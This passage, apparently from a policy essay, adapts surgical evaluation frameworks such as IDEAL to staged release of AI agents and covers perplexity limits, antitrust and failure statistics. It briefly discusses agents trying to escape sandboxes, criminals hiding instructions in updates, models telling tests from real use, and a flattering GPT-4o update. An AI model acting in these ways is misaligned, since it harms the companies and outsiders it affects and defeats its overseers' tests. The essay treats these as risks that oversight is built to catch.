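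On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that they wanted all frontier laboratories to share. OpenAI described putting human control ahead of building superintelligence as a commitment "every frontier lab should be willing to make". The writer Stephen Downes read the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits", because OpenAI wanted the limits to keep evolving.

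The objection is fair until someone specifies what a limit would measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is about eight. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting this disadvantage.

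Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training in which models learn to write code or solve scientific problems. Developers could also game it, and a limit on perplexity alone would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

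Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would leave. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, newer ones still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If that held for every developer, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23 under a limit, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. Developers would also probably work harder on later training once a limit stopped them from improving the earlier stage. A perplexity limit might therefore slow developers down, but their models would keep improving.

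The other difficulty is getting enough developers to join. If only the leading American companies stopped at a limit, the best open-weight developer could reach the level of their public models in about three months at its current pace, or later if it depended on copying them. The leaders would then have to bring it into the agreement or face the original problem again. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, although a hotline falls far short of a shared limit.

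Companies may also break the law by cooperating. Antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models could look like that kind of restriction. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

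Pachocki's version may carry less legal risk, since each company would adopt the limits for itself. But the subscribers sued over public statements, so even separate promises could attract a lawsuit if they look coordinated. A law would remove the need for companies to make an agreement. It would also bind the developers premise 5 is about, who would never have volunteered, at least within the country that passed it.

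## How far the surgical evidence carries over to AI

Even if developers or lawmakers agree on limits, someone still has to decide how much evidence justifies giving a particular system to more people. Surgeons have worked on a similar question about new operations for decades, but AI models differ from operations, so some of surgery's lessons are too optimistic for AI and others too pessimistic.

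### Where AI is the harder case

A failed operation usually harms only the patient, so surgeons who count harm to their patients will count nearly all of it. A failed AI system can also harm bystanders, so a developer who counts only harm to users could miss most of the harm.

Surgeons also make their mistakes separately. Suppose that 1,000 surgeons each have a 1 percent chance of picking up a dangerous habit. About ten of them will, and almost certainly no more than 25. If 1,000 hospitals instead use the same AI model, which has a 1 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw, the average is still ten hospitals, but either all of them have the flaw or none do. The first few surgeons' failures can warn the others, whereas a flaw in a shared model could do damage everywhere on the same day, especially if attackers find it first. This is a reason to avoid a sudden general release, but not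 a small trial.

Experience is also likely to transfer less well in AI than in surgery. A surgeon's hundredth gallbladder operation is much like the 99th, whereas new versions of a model can have different abilities and fail in different ways. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a product built on someone else's model can start to behave differently even when its own code hasn't changed. A hospital that tested the product in March may be using something different in June. Surgeons' skills transferred poorly even from one keyhole operation to another, so the surgical record gives little support to premise 2. AI developers probably have less reason than surgeons to be confident that their experience will transfer.

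Norway protected later patients by stopping taTME. A developer can likewise shut down a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it can't shut down the copies other people run once it has published the model's weights.

Whether anyone can catch a mistake in time also matters. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software that helps doctors make a diagnosis with software that guides a surgeon during an operation. A doctor can often check a doubtful diagnosis, but a surgeon who follows bad guidance may cut the bile duct before anyone can object. Similarly, people can read a chatbot's draft before they send it, but an agent may delete files before anyone looks. Years of fairly safe experience with chatbots are therefore weak evidence about the safety of agents.

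### Where AI developers have an advantage

Every surgeon has to learn by practising, even if thousands of others have already learned the same thing. In the earlier gallbladder example, if the first surgeon could copy their skill into the other 99, learning would cause 0.25 extra injuries in total instead of 25. AI developers can do something close to this by correcting a model once and giving every user the corrected version.

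Being able to copy a lesson to everyone is the biggest advantage AI has over surgery, and it makes learning from use much more valuable. But it also weakens premise 4. Surgeons need many patients partly because each surgeon needs practice. If a developer can copy lessons this way, it needs only enough users to learn each one once.

Developers can spread mistakes just as quickly. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o reached all ChatGPT users within about a day. Developers also can't give users good judgment by updating the software. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, note that doctors adjust how much they trust an AI system as they use it, and may come to trust it too much or too little. Each doctor still has to learn how much to trust the system, just as each surgeon has to learn a procedure.

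Developers can also keep better records than surgeons. Norway's cancer registry had no field for taTME, but a developer that hosts a model can log every request and answer. These logs are useful only if someone searches them, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in. Logging can also threaten privacy, and Zhou counts keeping sensitive requests for too long as a failure in itself.

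A log records what the model did, but often not what happened next. A developer may know that its chatbot advised someone to stop taking a medicine but never learn whether that person became ill. Surgical researchers follow patients for years to find out whether a cancer has returned, and AI developers should likewise track what happens to their users.

### What medical researchers already ask of AI

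DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues, is a checklist for reporting the first small studies in which doctors use an AI system to help treat real patients. Peter McCulloch, who helped create IDEAL, co-wrote it. The team consulted 151 experts from 18 countries and settled on 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI.

Researchers who follow DECIDE-AI report which version of the system they tested, how they prepared its users, and when and why those users rejected its advice. They also report the rate and apparent cause of significant errors, and whether anyone could correct them. If they change the system during the study, they report when and why, and whether the results changed afterwards. Surgeons following IDEAL report much the same at stage 2a. Some DECIDE-AI experts disliked mid-study changes, but the group accepted them at this early stage if researchers make them safely and report them openly.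 A fixed version can then go into a larger trial.

The DECIDE-AI checklist leaves out several things that matter for AI more broadly. It covers systems that advise people, not agents that act on their own. It has no item on users' trust or on whether users can understand the system's reasoning, because there was no accepted way to measure either. A comparison group is optional, and its developers dropped two items on cost. The checklist sets standards for how studies are reported, not how they are run. Researchers who never measured how quickly users learned can satisfy the item on learning by saying so and explaining why. A badly run study could therefore comply in full, and Vasey and colleagues warn against treating compliance as a sign of quality.

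Hani Marcus and colleagues published a version of IDEAL for surgical robots in 2024. The IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) explains that this version considers the device, the surgeon, the patient and the health system at each stage, and calls for continuous evaluation because one assessment cannot cover a robot whose AI or degree of autonomy changes. In the sequence Guzman and colleagues set out, researchers examine the AI separately, then test the robot on simulators, and only then try it on patients. The later stages follow ordinary IDEAL.

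Guzman and colleagues think IDEAL still does not address some problems peculiar to AI. One addition they favour is a change plan agreed in advance. American regulators let a manufacturer describe the changes it expects to make to a device, the tests each change must pass, and the risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. Such plans suit small, predictable updates, but one would be much harder to write for the next frontier model, because nobody can list all the abilities it will gain.

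Another gap is whether a stage applies to a whole system or to one use of it. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* suggests giving a robot a separate stage for each type of operation. Separate stages for each task would also help with general-purpose AI. A model could be at stage 4 for translating menus and stage 0 for running a hospital's computer network, but a general release can make it available for both at once.

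The closest existing model for AI developers is IDEAL-AI, which Saini, Jassar and colleagues propose for AI in radiology and brain surgery in *From scanner to scalpel* (2026). They argue that the number of cases cannot determine a system's stage, because an algorithm may have learned from millions of old records without ever being in live use. They want a silent trial, where feasible, before doctors rely on a system, so that it processes new cases without affecting anyone's treatment. Hospitals would decide in advance when to stop the system or restore an older version, and each major update would go back to an earlier stage. They illustrate the scheme with software that outlines brain tumours, but do not test whether patients do better under it.

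### An AI agent in stages

Suppose a developer builds an agent that installs security fixes on companies' computers. Project Glasswing's partners found that making such repairs took longer than finding the flaws, so the agent could do a lot of good. It would also need wide powers. A job counts as a serious failure if the agent shuts down a service people depend on, exposes private data, or acts on a computer outside the company it works for.

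The table shows how the developer could adapt IDEAL. The numbers are illustrative, but the developer should publish its real ones before it starts.

| Stage | Users | Question | What the developer records | When to widen access | When to hold or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Preclinical | None; sealed copies of company networks | Does the agent respect its limits, even when it cannot finish a job? | Every action and every attempt to get out | No serious failure in 3,000 jobs, including impossible ones | Hold after any attempt to get out, until testers know the cause and have repeated the tests |
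| 1: Idea | Twenty of the developer's staff, who approve each step | Does it work on real computers? | Every action, and each step that staff refuse | No serious failure in 300 jobs | Return to stage 0 after a serious failure |
| 2a: Development | Five volunteer companies; the agent runs silently at first, then acts with approval | Is it stable enough for a wider test? | Each change to the agent, the reason, and the results before and after | No serious failure in 3,000 jobs with one unchanged version | Hold during major changes; withdraw after a serious failure |
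| 2b: Exploration | 100 varied companies; the agent acts alone on computers that staff can quickly restore | Where does it fail, and do users notice? | Results for each type of company, users' corrections, and complaints from outsiders | No serious failure in 30,000 jobs | Hold if one type of company does clearly worse; withdraw after a serious failure |
| 3: Assessment | 1,000 companies, half of them chosen at random to wait six months | Is it better than current practice? | Break-ins, breakdowns and harm to outsiders in both groups | Fewer break-ins, with no increase in other serious harm | Hold if the result is unclear; withdraw if companies with the agent do worse |
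| 4: Long-term study | Any company, with new customers joining in batches | Do rare or late harms appear? | All serious failures, in a registry shared with other developers | No wider stage | Withdraw a version whose failures exceed a published limit; send major updates back to stage 0 |

The agent starts with computers that staff can restore for the same reason surgeons start with less dangerous cases. In *Prospective development study of the Versius Surgical System*, surgeons learning to operate through the mouth with a new robot treated benign conditions before moving on to cancers.

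Each stage should also last long enough for slow harms to appear. Suppose stage 2b runs at 10,000 jobs a month, the agent causes one serious failure in every 1,000 jobs, and each failure takes a month to discover. By the time the developer learns of the first failure, about ten more will have happened. Starting with fewer jobs a month would reduce that number.

Someone other than the developer should confirm that the agent has met each condition.

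### What a record without failures proves

The job counts in the table come from a simple calculation. If every job has the same probability *p* of a serious failure, and the jobs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* jobs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. After *n* jobs without a serious failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

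3/*n*.

The 300 jobs at stage 1 show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. The 3,000 at stage 2a lower the bound to one in 1,000, and the 30,000 at stage 2b to one in 10,000. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 jobs has only a 5 percent chance of getting through stage 2b. One that fails once in 100,000 has a 74 percent chance, so the rule will sometimes hold back a fairly good agent.

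After a failure, the developer will want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more cautious to count the failure and assume the fix changed nothing. With one failure in *n* jobs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.74/*n*, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,740 jobs in total. If the failure came at job 100, the developer needs about 4,640 more jobs, compared with 3,000 if it restarted the count. If the failure came at job 2,500, restarting the count is the stricter rule in this simple version. A careful developer could use whichever rule requires more jobs.

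None of this helps much with catastrophes. Suppose that after general release the agent does 10 million jobs a year, and the developer wants to be 95 percent confident that a catastrophe will happen less than once in ten years. The rate must then be below one in 100 million jobs, and showing this would take 300 million jobs without a catastrophe, or 30 years of general use. If the number of jobs per year stays the same, this level of confidence requires a record without catastrophes three times as long as the interval the developer wants to show. Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

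Even the 30-year figure assumes that the jobs are independent, which they may not be. If failures depend on how a company has set up its network, 30,000 jobs at 100 companies are closer to 100 trials than to 30,000. The upper bound is then 3 percent of companies instead of one job in 10,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a safety system for a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make reliability assessments extremely optimistic.

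The tests may also never include the conditions that cause failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) raises this possibility for badly generated test cases. Suppose the agent fails only when a criminal hides instructions in a software update. If no criminal has tried this yet, a million jobs without a failure provide no evidence about that danger. Testers have to plant such instructions themselves, but this works less well if the model can tell tests from real use.

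Someone also has to notice a failure before it can be counted. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. If the developer's monitors catch only half of serious failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Finally, the record covers only one version of the agent. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examine what we can infer from an old system's failures about a replacement that people believe is better. Engineers have long made such inferences about mechanical equipment, but they are harder to make about software. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an update to the agent has introduced a new fault that causes a serious failure in one job in 1,000. The old version's clean record cannot rule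 this out, however long it is. If a version without the fault would never fail, about 2,400 jobs with the new version and no serious failure would reduce the chance that the fault exists from 10 percent to 1 percent. For a fault that causes a serious failure in one job in 100,000, it would take about 240,000 jobs.

A model may be out of date before it has passed every stage. Surgical researchers have the same problem, and *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* warns that new robots can quickly make an assessment obsolete. Repeating the stages for a newer model should be faster, because the developer already has the sealed networks, the monitors and the volunteer companies. At 10,000 jobs a month, repeating the 30,000 jobs of stage 2b would take three months.
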